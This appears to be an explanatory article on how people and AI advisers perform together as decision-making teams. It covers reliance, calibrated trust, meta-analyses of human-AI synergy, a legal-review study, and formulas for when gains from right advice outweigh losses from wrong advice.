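# Human-AI team performance when the AI is wrong

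## How people and AI systems make a decision together

In human-AI decision-making, an AI system gives advice on a case and a person makes the final decision. It is common in healthcare, and schools and businesses use it too. Researchers call the person and the system a team. The hope is that they make different mistakes, so each can make up for some of the other's. But a model that usually gives good advice sometimes gives bad advice, and the two often look the same. How well the person can tell them apart largely determines whether the team achieves augmentation (doing better than the person alone) or synergy (doing better than both the person alone and the AI alone).

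### The advice arrangement

For example, a radiologist in a screening programme may read mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, with help from a model. The model processes each image first and adds an output, such as a box around a suspicious region or a score for how likely cancer is. The radiologist looks at both the image and the output, then decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. The model's output affects the woman's care only through that decision.

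Since the early 2000s, companies have sold software that marks a region for the doctor to inspect, and later deep-learning products also rate how suspicious the finding is (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). Both leave the reading to the radiologist. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medicine and imaging, said in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can in some ways slow radiology down, because someone has to check whether every detection is true or false.

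Researchers often call this set-up a judge-advisor system, with the person as judge. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes two versions by when the person sees the AI's output. In the sequential version, the radiologist commits to a reading before seeing the model's output, and may then revise it. In the concurrent version, the radiologist sees the image and the output together. This leaves no unaided reading against which to measure the effect of the advice, and the output may pull the radiologist's judgement towards it, an effect known as anchoring.

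### Two other ways to divide the work

A deferral system decides some cases and passes the others to a person. The simplest rule passes a case on when the model's confidence falls below a cut-off. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that this rule ignores how good the human is at the cases passed on. In 2018, Madras and colleagues proposed a remedy called "learning to defer", which trains two networks together, one to classify cases and one to choose who decides. Training applies a penalty of one unit for each wrong decision, whoever makes it, and a further fixed penalty for each case that goes to the human. To keep the total low, the system should hand over a case only when the human's chance of error plus the fixed penalty is smaller than the model's chance of error. Suppose that on a blurred scan the model has a 30% chance of being wrong and the radiologist 35%.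 A confidence rule would probably send the scan to the radiologist, but the learned rule would leave it to the model if it estimated both chances well.

In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for a breast-screening system that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist still reads every other examination. Constantin adds that the company's own headline study tested a different mode of use. Results from radiologists who read with AI advice do not carry over to scans that no radiologist sees, because no one is there to correct the model's errors or override its correct answers.

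*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes delegation, which is letting an AI act without knowing its output, from adoption, which is looking at an output and deciding what to do with it. A screening programme that installs a deferral system delegates once for a whole class of scans, while a radiologist with an advisory tool makes an adoption decision on every scan.

The work can also be split within a case, so that the AI does one part of the task. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), an influential review, defines automation as technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes, and a tool may do only one of these. Software that measures a lump gives the radiologist no diagnosis to accept or reject, so its errors enter the decision as wrong measurements. The distinction between doing part of the task and giving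 advice is not always clear. *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a product from the company Aidoc that analyses chest X-rays and generates preliminary report text. A draft report contains findings, and a radiologist who signs it has taken the model's advice on each of them.

### The four cells

In a simplified version of the earlier example, the radiologist with the advisory tool has only two options, "call back" and "normal". On any scan, the radiologist working alone would have been right or wrong, and so would the tool. This gives four cases, and the radiologist has to do something different in each to reach a good final decision.

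| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right alone** | Both have the correct answer. Keep it. | Hold to one's own answer against the advice. |
| **Person wrong alone** | Give up one's own answer and take the advice. | Find the correct answer although the advice supports the wrong one. |

In an invented example of 100 scans, the model and the radiologist are both right on 78, only the model is right on 12, only the radiologist is right on 6, and both are wrong on 4. The model alone therefore scores 90, and the radiologist alone scores 84. The team's score depends on what the radiologist does with the 18 scans where only one of them is right. The team scores 90 if the radiologist always accepts the model's advice and 84 if the radiologist always ignores it. Siding with the right party in every disagreement would give 96, and siding with the wrong one every time would give 78.

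In the other 82 cases, the radiologist and the model agree, so choosing between their answers cannot improve the result. When both are right, the team errs only if the radiologist abandons a correct reading that the model has just confirmed. When both are wrong, agreement does some harm, because a matching second opinion is normally a reason to stop looking. The radiologist might still look again and find the cancer, but the model's advice gives them no reason to.

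When the person and the AI are both wrong, the team has a better chance of recovering if the question is open-ended. With only two options, both must have chosen the same wrong answer. On an open-ended question such as a diagnosis, a doctor can suspect one disease while the model proposes another, and the disagreement may lead the doctor to consider a third. Gor and colleagues found that teams answering trivia questions sometimes reach a correct answer that neither party had at first. So the rule that a team can gain only when its members disagree holds strictly when the task is to choose between their two answers.

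### Over-reliance, under-reliance and calibrated trust

Over-reliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. For example, a radiologist over-relies on a model by dropping a justified suspicion because the model's output was "normal", and under-relies on it by dismissing a correct flag.

Researchers define over-reliance differently. What Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view counts every acceptance of wrong advice, including cases where a radiologist would have misread the scan anyway. Schemmer and colleagues introduced a narrower definition in 2023, which counts only the cases in which the person was right at first, saw wrong advice and switched. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses the narrower definition because, when a person's first answer matches the advice, an observer cannot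 tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. The narrower count measures the damage that the advice did, and "overturned correct judgment" is a clearer name for it. A hospital that uses a radiologist as a safeguard would want the broader count, because it measures how often wrong advice went through.

How often people follow an AI's advice is a poor guide to how well the team performs. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a case in which the AI is right two-thirds of the time and the person follows it two-thirds of the time. In 90 two-option cases, the advice would be right on 60 and the person would follow it on 60. If those are the same 60, the person corrects every error and the team scores 100%. But if the person follows all 30 wrong recommendations and 30 of the right ones, and overrides the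 other 30 right ones, the team scores 33.3% with the same rate of reliance.

Reliance is different from trust. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour that trust influences but does not determine. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or may have to use a machine they distrust because they have no other choice.

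Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See add two further properties. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity is whether trust follows the system's performance on a particular function or at a particular moment rather than overall. Together, these properties mean that someone deciding a single case should rely on the advice as much as the system's reliability on that case warrants. For example, a model might be right on 95% of all mammograms but only 70% of those with dense tissue, where the radiologist is right 85% of the time. Trust at the 95% level would be accurate on average but much too high for the dense scans, where the radiologist should be most willing to overrule the model.

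Calibration is a more reasonable thing to ask of people than appropriate reliance as it is usually defined. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that the literature has not settled the term, but reports the usual definition as agreeing with the AI when it is correct and disagreeing when it is incorrect. Nobody can do this reliably without already knowing the answer. Suppose the model is right on 90% of some kind of scan and the radiologist on 70%, with independent errors. In 100 scans they will disagree on 34, and the model will be right on 27 of those. If nothing else distinguishes the 34 scans, the radiologist should take the model's advice every time. Doing so corrects 27 of the radiologist's errors and introduces 7 new ones, which all count as over-reliance even though the policy was sensible. It also leaves the team at 90%, the same as the model alone. To beat the model, the radiologist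 needs some sign, in the image or in the output, that identifies at least some of the 7.

### From autopilots to language models

These ideas predate the AI systems they now describe. They come from research on people working with automatic controllers in aircraft, ships and industrial plants. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted the ways people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is over-reliance, which includes failing to monitor the machine and making biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate whatever they can, without regard for the effect on human performance, and leave the operator with the remaining tasks.

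Lee and See give examples of the first two failures. The crew of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as the autopilot crashed the plane. On the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the automatic navigation system malfunctioned, nobody intervened, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills instead rejected the automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

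Parasuraman and Riley describe false alarms as a common cause of disuse, often because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Medical screening for rare conditions also produces many false alarms. Von Felten and colleagues cite figures for mammography in a population where 1% of women have breast cancer: the test detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. Among 1,000 women, 8 of the 10 with cancer test positive, but so do 99 of the 990 without it, so only about 7% of positive results are true. A model with the same error rates would give a radiologist about twelve false positives for every true one. The radiologist would start to discount the model's positive results and eventually dismiss a correct one.

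Lee and See focused on trust and asked what makes it match the machine's abilities. Later researchers asked the same question about models that recommend an answer for each case, rather than controllers that a person supervises. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that most of this work used tasks with a clear standard of correctness. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are harder to fit into this scheme because their answers can be partly correct or can concern questions with no agreed answer. They also present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident prose as fact. A page of chatbot text may contain a dozen claims that belong in different cells of the table, but readers tend to judge the page as a whole.

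Language models also make it harder to distinguish helping with a task from doing it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) compares them with earlier aids. A calculator computes but does not decide what to compute, and a book holds facts but does not apply them, whereas an AI assistant can often return a complete and correct answer to the whole task. People can now ask for advice on a case, ask for the finished work, or let an AI agent carry out the task with little supervision. With an agent, a person may never see the individual outputs, so there is no advice to accept or reject along the way. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore count it as over-reliance when someone accepts a wrong output or hands a task to a system that should not have had it.

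## What it means for a team to do worse than its members

In the invented example of 100 scans, the radiologist scored 84 alone and the model scored 90. Suppose the team scores 87. The hospital can correctly report a success compared with the radiologist alone, because errors fell from 16 to 13, but a critic can also correctly report a failure compared with the model alone, which made only 10 errors.

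### Three comparisons

Researchers test for augmentation by comparing a team's score with that of the human alone, and for synergy by comparing it with that of the human or the AI alone, whichever is higher. They can also compare it with the AI's score alone. A team that does worse than its better member may still do much better than the other. The team in the example would do worse than both only if it scored below 84.

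*Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* compared physicians, an AI, and physicians working with the AI on five clinical cases. Physicians alone averaged 28.97 points, the AI alone 33.80, and physicians with the AI 33.62. The team's lead over physicians alone was statistically significant, but its small deficit against the AI was not. The paper reports the improvement over physicians alone as 116.1%, although 33.62 is only 16% more than 28.97. Using the AI clearly improved the physicians' scores, but the study detected no improvement in the AI's score from adding physicians.

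Many studies compare the team only with the human working alone. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a 2025 review, pooled 23 studies of clinicians reading with and without AI. With AI, sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) went from 66% to 79%, and specificity (the share of cancer-free patients they correctly cleared) from 82% to 87%. The review reports the overall difference as not significant. Even a much larger gain would not show whether the AI alone would have scored higher than the clinicians using it.

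The right comparison depends on the alternatives. If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, the AI alone is not an option, so the team should be compared with the doctor alone. If an organisation could let the AI decide, it needs to know whether the person improves on the AI's answers.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments that reported the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the team. The search returned 5,126 papers, of which 74 met this and the other criteria for inclusion. Those papers described 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many of the experiments tested several versions of a team or measured performance in several ways, so they yielded 370 comparisons.

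Some experiments measured accuracy, others error or quality, and nobody can average percentage points with quality ratings. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore converted every result to Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in units of the spread between participants:

*g* = (1 − 3/(4*N* − 9)) × (team mean − baseline mean) / pooled standard deviation

*N* is the total number of participants. The first factor corrects for the fact that small samples tend to exaggerate differences, and it is about 0.99 with 100 participants. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a team that averages 5 points above the baseline has a *g* of about 0.5. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the same gain gives a *g* of about 1. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

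| Baseline for the team | Pooled *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| AI alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| Better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Worse of the two | 1.14 | 0.90 to 1.38 |

On average, AI advice helped people, but the teams did worse than their better member and much better than their weaker one. The paper's discussion is unclear on this point because it describes the teams as worse than "either the human alone or the AI alone", which can be read as worse than both.

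The 0.30 against the AI alone looks odd beside the −0.23 because it averages two very different groups of results. In 249 comparisons the AI was better than the human, and the team did worse than the AI by about 0.53. In the other 121 the human was better, and the team beat the AI by about 2.20, a modest achievement because the AI was the weaker party. The average is therefore nearly useless as a guide to any particular team.

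The team scored above both of its members in 140 (44%) of the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy on decision tasks, so −0.23 does not mean that synergy is rare.

### Which teams gained

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that gains and losses varied with the type of task. On decision tasks, where people choose from set options or give a number, the team did worse on average than its better member (*g* = −0.27). On creation tasks, which call for an open-ended response, it did better (*g* = 0.19). MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the press release for the study, gives spotting deepfakes and diagnosing patients as examples of decisions, and summarising social media posts as an example of creation. Only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creation, and their average is not significantly different from zero. The difference between the two types is significant, so there is good evidence that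 teams had better results on creation tasks than on decision tasks, but only weak evidence that creation tasks produced synergy.

The proposed reason is that creation tasks include routine parts that a person can leave to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each produced a complete answer, and the person chose between them. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that dividing the work would do better, but only three experiments fixed a division in advance, and their results differ. In one, physical therapists gave feedback on the patient features behind a system's assessments and reached 93% with it, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the system alone. In another, a model kept the images it was predicted to classify better than a person and passed the rest to its human partners. Together they reached 84%, compared with 67% for people alone and 75%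 for the model alone. In the third, people who edited AI-written summaries produced worse ones (5.5 out of 7) than people who wrote their own (5.8).

Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output made no significant difference to how teams performed relative to their better member. Teams averaged −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them, and −0.12 with confidence displays and −0.29 without them. These are averages over many designs, so a particular kind of explanation may still help.

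Which party was better alone mattered far more. When the human was better, the team outperformed both members, with a *g* of 0.46. When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone, with a *g* of −0.54. Yet people improved more on their solo performance when the AI was better (0.74) than when the human was better (0.40), which suggests that they can make good use of a strong AI. The team still fell short because this improvement didn't close the gap between the human and the AI.

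### Hotel reviews and birds

In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with two tasks from one study. The AI scored 73% at spotting fake hotel reviews, while people alone scored 55% and the team 69%. The AI also scored 73% at identifying birds, while people alone scored 81% and the team 90%.

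In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) recruited 225 online workers, about 25 for each combination of task and condition, and had each label 30 items. The "AI" was a set of prepared outputs. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, 2 of 5 items of one difficult type and 1 of 5 of another, or 73% overall. The researchers told participants that it was 90% accurate.

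Some participants also saw a short warning on the ten difficult items, such as that the model was only 20% accurate on this type. The team scores of 69% and 90% match this condition, in which people scored about 14 points higher on reviews and 8 points higher on birds than people with no AI. Without the warnings, the AI's advice did not significantly improve overall scores on either task. On one of the difficult types, two similar woodpeckers, people who saw only the AI's answer did significantly worse than people with no AI. So the comparison between the two tasks uses teams that had been told where the AI fails, unlike most people who use AI.

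A third task in the same study is a harder test of the hypothesis. People classified satellite images with about 90% accuracy on their own, so they should have been the best judges of when to overrule the AI. Cabrera and colleagues' account supports this, since participants found and fixed the AI's errors without any warning. Yet the team did not score significantly higher than people alone, because an AI with 73% accuracy could add little to their performance. Knowing when to trust themselves protects people from bad advice, but the team can do better than people alone only if the AI is also right where they are wrong.

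The hotel reviews had only two possible answers, so a warning that the AI was 20% accurate meant that the opposite answer was right 80% of the time. Participants scored 69%. People who score 55% on a two-way choice may well be unable to judge a review, but participants could have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%, without reading any reviews, by reversing the AI's answer on every flagged one and following it on the rest.

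In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People who did well alone tended to do well with the AI, but the correlation was at most 0.64. In the model that Riedl and Weidmann fitted to the data, the chance that someone with a right answer would switch to a wrong one did not depend on their ability. This is evidence against the hypothesis that better judges know better when to trust themselves, but it doesn't settle the question, because Vaccaro and colleagues compared tasks rather than people.

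A simpler explanation is that people lean towards their own answers. Suppose a person who disagrees with the AI accepts its advice half the time when the AI is right and a fifth of the time when it is wrong. Out of 100 items, both are right on 60, only the AI is right on 20 and only the person is right on 10. The AI alone scores 80, the person 70 and the team 78, which is worse than the AI. If instead only the AI is right on 10 and only the person is right on 20, the person scores 80, the AI 70 and the team 81, which is better than both. The person is equally able to tell good advice from bad in the two cases, but leaning towards their own answers does much more harm when the AI is the more accurate of the two.

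### Old systems and average scores

Results in the meta-analysis vary between experiments far more than chance would produce. *I*², an estimate of the share of this variation not due to sampling error, was 97.7% for synergy. The task and the relative strength of the human and the AI account for some of the variation, but much of it remains unexplained.

The AI systems are also old. More than a quarter of the comparisons used what the paper calls shallow models, which are simpler than deep learning. Teams using these models did much worse relative to their better member (−0.59) than teams using deep learning (−0.02). The average also rose with the year of publication, from −0.56 in 2020 and −0.47 in 2021 to 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in 2023. By the end of the period, there was no longer evidence of a loss, but there was no clear evidence of a gain either.

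Researchers mostly chose to study decisions that the AI already made better than people did. Vaccaro and colleagues also had to leave out tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone, where working together might matter most. The 0.64 for augmentation may be too high, because they found signs that studies showing a benefit over humans alone were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for synergy.

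A referee raised a more basic objection to an early draft, in comments that appear in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. People insist on human involvement in bail decisions or radiology because they worry about rare, serious errors, which average performance does not capture. A team could score lower than the AI on average and still be the better choice if the person stops the few most harmful errors. The researchers agreed that this was important and added a call for measures that weight errors by how much harm they do. Their pooled figures still depend on what the original experiments measured, which was often overall accuracy.

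### Results with generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, they had AI agents search for papers, select them, and extract and pool their results. The release of October 26, 2026 covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Teams again did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.53 over 1,955 comparisons), but again did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without eight outlying experiments). The improvement that seemed to be under way in 2022 and 2023 has not carried over to generative AI.

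Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest, more than nine in ten, can show whether the AI helped people but not whether people helped the AI. The 2026 analysis also links explanations to larger gains over humans alone, which the 2024 analysis did not, and links dividing the work to better results on both measures. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these links as exploratory because experiments that differ in one feature usually differ in others too.

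Individual studies with generative AI do find synergy on decision tasks, even when the AI is better at the task than the people are. In the data that Riedl and Weidmann analysed, people working alone answered 55.5% of the questions correctly, and the language model GPT-4o alone answered 71% correctly. People working with GPT-4o did better than either. People also improved when they worked with a much weaker model that scored 39% alone.

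Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which 1,621 people received a fixed recommendation with an explanation and could not ask questions. On average, the teams achieved synergy, meaning they did better than either the person or the AI alone. But on every item that the AI got wrong, the team did worse than people working alone. A team's average therefore depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong on the chosen items. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the items as a sample from a larger pool, they still found synergy on two tasks about judging sentiment, but not on a third about logical reasoning.

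### Reviewing default judgments

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) tested a team on legal work. A court can issue a default judgment against someone who does not respond to a lawsuit. In Los Angeles debt cases, staff first have about four minutes per case to check the creditor's documents against more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects serious enough to rule out a default judgment.

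Researchers built an assistant on the language model GPT-4.1 that recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each requirement and links to the passages it relied on. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave them up to ten minutes per case, some with the assistant and some without. Across requirements, students with the assistant were on average 5.3 percentage points more accurate, and they took about a quarter less time.

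| Requirement | Defective cases out of 204 | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim within the time limit | 32 | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 6 | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 0 | 95% | 96% | 98% |
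| Sworn declaration | 0 | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 90% | 93% | 91% |

The AI was better than the students on all seven requirements. In the 2024 meta-analysis, teams tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the humans, but here the team outperformed both on six requirements. Its lead over the AI was only one to three points, and Worledge and colleagues did not show it to be statistically significant, so the evidence is much stronger for augmentation than for synergy. They suggest that the students and the assistant made different errors, and that checking a cited passage is quicker than searching some 55 pages for it. The students saw either both the recommendations and the citations or neither, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the citations.

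The table also supports the referee's objection about averages. Only 6 of the 204 cases had a defective record of ownership, so a reviewer who approved everything would have scored 97% on that requirement, higher than the students, the AI or the team. On the debtor's address, the team's accuracy was seven points higher than that of the unaided students, but it caught 12 of the 19 defects where they caught 13. On the amount requested, the one requirement where the team scored below the AI, students had almost the same accuracy with the assistant as without it, but they caught 17 of the 18 defects with it and only 11 without it. A single accuracy figure counts approving an excessive request the same as needlessly rejecting a valid one, even though the first error lets a creditor take more than the complaint allows from someone who is not there to object.

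Students with the assistant caught most of its wrong recommendations, but across the requirements they accepted some on cases that unaided students had judged correctly. The team still did better overall than unaided students because the assistant's correct recommendations prevented more errors than its wrong ones caused.

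## How gains from right advice and losses from wrong advice add up

In the Los Angeles debt cases, right advice prevented more errors than wrong advice caused. Whether that happens in other cases depends on how often the AI is right and on how the team performs when the AI is right and when it is wrong. A short formula shows when a team will do worse than the person alone, worse than the AI alone, or worse than both.

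### The formula and its two thresholds

Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *a* the team's accuracy on the items the AI gets right, and *b* the team's accuracy on the items the AI gets wrong. The team's overall accuracy *T* is then

*T* = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

Suppose the AI is right on 80 of 100 items, and the team gets 90% of those right and 40% of the other 20. The team scores 72 + 8 = 80, the same as the AI alone.

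To compare the team with the person, assume for now that people working alone have the same accuracy, *h*, on both kinds of item. The team does worse than the person when *T* is less than *h*. If *a* is greater than *b*, this happens when

*p* < (*h* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

The AI alone scores *p*, so the team does worse than the AI when *T* is less than *p*, which happens when

*p* > *b* / (1 − *a* + *b*)

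The second condition is equivalent to *p* × (1 − *a*) > (1 − *p*) × *b*. The left side is the share of items on which the AI is right but the team answers wrongly, and the right side is the share on which the AI is wrong but the team answers correctly.

A team does worse than both the person and the AI alone only if *p* is above the AI threshold, *b* / (1 − *a* + *b*), and below the human threshold, (*h* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*). If the AI threshold is higher, no value of *p* meets both conditions, and the team does better than both for any *p* between the thresholds. Calculating *T* for an AI exactly as accurate as the person (*p* = *h*) shows which case applies. If *T* is below *h*, some values of *p* make the team worse than both and none produce synergy. If *T* is above *h*, some values produce synergy and none make the team worse than both.

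### Two worked examples

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports an experiment with a chatbot that gave wrong answers about half the time, in which *a* = 71.0%, *b* = 31.5% and *h* = 45.8%. The human threshold is (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5), or about 36%. The AI threshold is 31.5 / (100 − 71.0 + 31.5), or about 52%. The team therefore does worse than the person alone if the AI's accuracy is under 36%, worse than the AI alone if it is over 52%, and better than both in between.

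Suppose a second team has *a* = 60%, *b* = 20% and *h* = 55%. The human threshold is 35/40, or 87.5%, and the AI threshold is 20/60, or about 33%. The team does worse than both the human alone and the AI alone for any AI accuracy between 33% and 87.5%.

| AI alone | Team in the chatbot experiment (human alone 45.8%) | Invented team (human alone 55%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43%, worse than the human | 32%, worse than the human |
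| 50% | 51%, better than both | 40%, worse than both |
| 70% | 59%, worse than the AI | 48%, worse than both |
| 90% | 67%, worse than the AI | 56%, worse than the AI |

The invented team would have to use advice oddly to produce these numbers. If its members always choose either their own answer or the AI's, and keep their own when the two agree, they must accept right advice in only 11% of the cases where they were wrong, but wrong advice in 64% of the cases where they were right.

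A team that only chooses between two answers has to make this kind of mistake to do worse than both the person and the AI. Let *s* be the share of right advice that people accept when they were wrong, and *w* the share of wrong advice that they accept when they were right. Let *x* be the share of items that only the AI gets right, and *y* the share that only the person gets right. The team does worse than the person if *x* × *s* < *y* × *w*, and worse than the AI if *y* × (1 − *w*) < *x* × (1 − *s*). Both can be true only if *s* is smaller than *w*, so people must accept wrong advice more readily than right advice. This doesn't depend on people being equally accurate on both kinds of item.

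People usually adopt the AI's answer more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Riedl and Weidmann looked at 1,395 answers on which a person and a language model disagreed. They added the share of their own right answers that people kept to the share of the AI's right answers that people adopted (*s*). The sum is 1 for someone who pays no attention to which answer is right. The observed sum was 1.47, so *s* was about 47 percentage points higher than the share of the AI's wrong answers that people adopted (*w*).

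A team can still do worse than either the person or the AI alone if the AI's wrong answers are more convincing than its right ones, as they might be on a puzzle with a tempting wrong solution. It can also lose accuracy for reasons unrelated to choosing between answers, such as when the AI distracts people or leads them to drop an answer it agrees with. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that people using GPT-4o went from a right answer to a wrong one on 8.6% of items, and that the AI was right on most of those items.

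### Users adjust to the AI

The thresholds hold only if *a* and *b* stay the same as *p* changes, but people who learn how reliable an AI is will probably change how they use it. If the chatbot in the first example were right 95% of the time, users would have good reason to check it less, which would raise *a* and lower *b*. If it were right 20% of the time, they would probably stop listening to it, and both *a* and *b* would move towards *h*. The 36% threshold therefore applies to people who keep using a poor chatbot as if it were right half the time.

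The evidence on how far users adjust their reliance to an AI's accuracy is mixed. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues, which found that updates making an AI more accurate could make the team less accurate, because people relied on it too much. Riedl and Weidmann found no such effect. When GPT-4o was wrong, people changed a right answer to a wrong one in an estimated 10.0% of cases, compared with 12.9% for the much weaker model. The weaker model did more damage mainly because it was wrong far more often. But each person answered only a limited number of questions with one model, and may not have had time to learn how far to trust it.

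People also differ in how much they defer to an AI. Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues and found that deference varied between participants about half as much as skill did on one task, and nearly as much on the other two. Someone who defers a lot will look skilled with an AI that is usually right and unskilled with one that is often wrong. A hospital that picked its best AI users by their scores with one model might therefore have to reassess them when the model is updated.

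### Why a better AI can leave the team further behind

If *a* and *b* stay the same, each extra point of AI accuracy adds *a* − *b* points to the team's score, or about 0.4 points in the chatbot example. Improving the AI's accuracy from 60% to 90% would raise the team's score from 55% to 67% and increase its lead over the person alone from 9 points to 21. But the team would go from 5 points behind the AI to 23.

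The 2024 meta-analysis found the same pattern. As an AI improves, the team has more right answers to reject and fewer wrong ones to correct. If *b* stayed at 31.5%, people would have to raise *a* from 71% to 96.5% to match an AI that is 90% accurate.

A team's gain over the person alone may be a poor measure of how well people use advice. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that many studies found such a gain mainly because the AI was more accurate than the people. Those people could have improved simply by accepting the AI's answer every time.

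### Error overlap

People are rarely equally accurate on the items an AI gets right and the items it gets wrong. A blurred scan is hard for both a radiologist and a model, so their errors tend to fall on the same scans. Let *h*₁ be the person's accuracy when the AI is right and *h*₀ their accuracy when it is wrong. The team's lead over the person is then

*p* × (*a* − *h*₁) − (1 − *p*) × (*h*₀ − *b*)

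This is the gain from right advice multiplied by how often the advice is right, minus the loss from wrong advice multiplied by how often it is wrong. The AI threshold stays the same because *h* does not appear in it.

Riedl and Weidmann measured the gains from right advice and the losses from wrong advice for the three tasks in the 2021 experiment. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the AI accuracy at which the two would cancel out if neither changed.

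| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Team | Gain when AI right (points) | Loss when AI wrong (points) | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 84% | 87.7% | 91.2% | 6.3 | 10.9 | 63% |
| Beer reviews | 84% | 81.5% | 88.9% | 11.3 | 13.2 | 54% |
| Logical reasoning | 65% | 58.2% | 69.3% | 24.7 | 14.2 | 37% |

On book reviews, teams gained 6.3 points over people alone when the AI's recommendation was right and lost 10.9 points when it was wrong. The AI was right 84% of the time, so the team's overall lead was 0.84 × 6.3 − 0.16 × 10.9, or about 3.5 points. The losses are rough estimates, because the AI was wrong on only seven or eight items per task.

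Overlap also limits how well a team can do by choosing between two answers, since the team cannot choose correctly when both are wrong. Suppose an AI scores 80 out of 100 and a person scores 70. As in an earlier example, the person accepts the AI's advice in half of the disagreements where the AI is right and a fifth of those where the person is right.

| Where the errors fall | Only AI right | Only person right | Both wrong | Best possible score | Team |
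|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person also makes all of the AI's errors | 10 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 75 |
| The errors are unrelated | 24 | 14 | 6 | 94 | 79 |
| The two never make the same error | 30 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 81 |

The person and the AI are equally accurate in all three rows, and the person treats advice the same way, but the team does better than the AI only in the last row. High overlap does have one benefit, which is that the AI in the first row is never wrong where the person is right, so its advice can't overturn a correct judgment.

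In the 2021 experiment, people were about as accurate on the items the AI got wrong as on the others, so the teams had plenty of room to outperform their better member. They achieved between 21% and 38% of the gain that perfect choices would have brought. Other tasks leave less room. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items.

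### The No Free Lunch theorem

One way to choose between two answers is to go with whoever is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that this is not safe, even if both parties judge their own confidence well.

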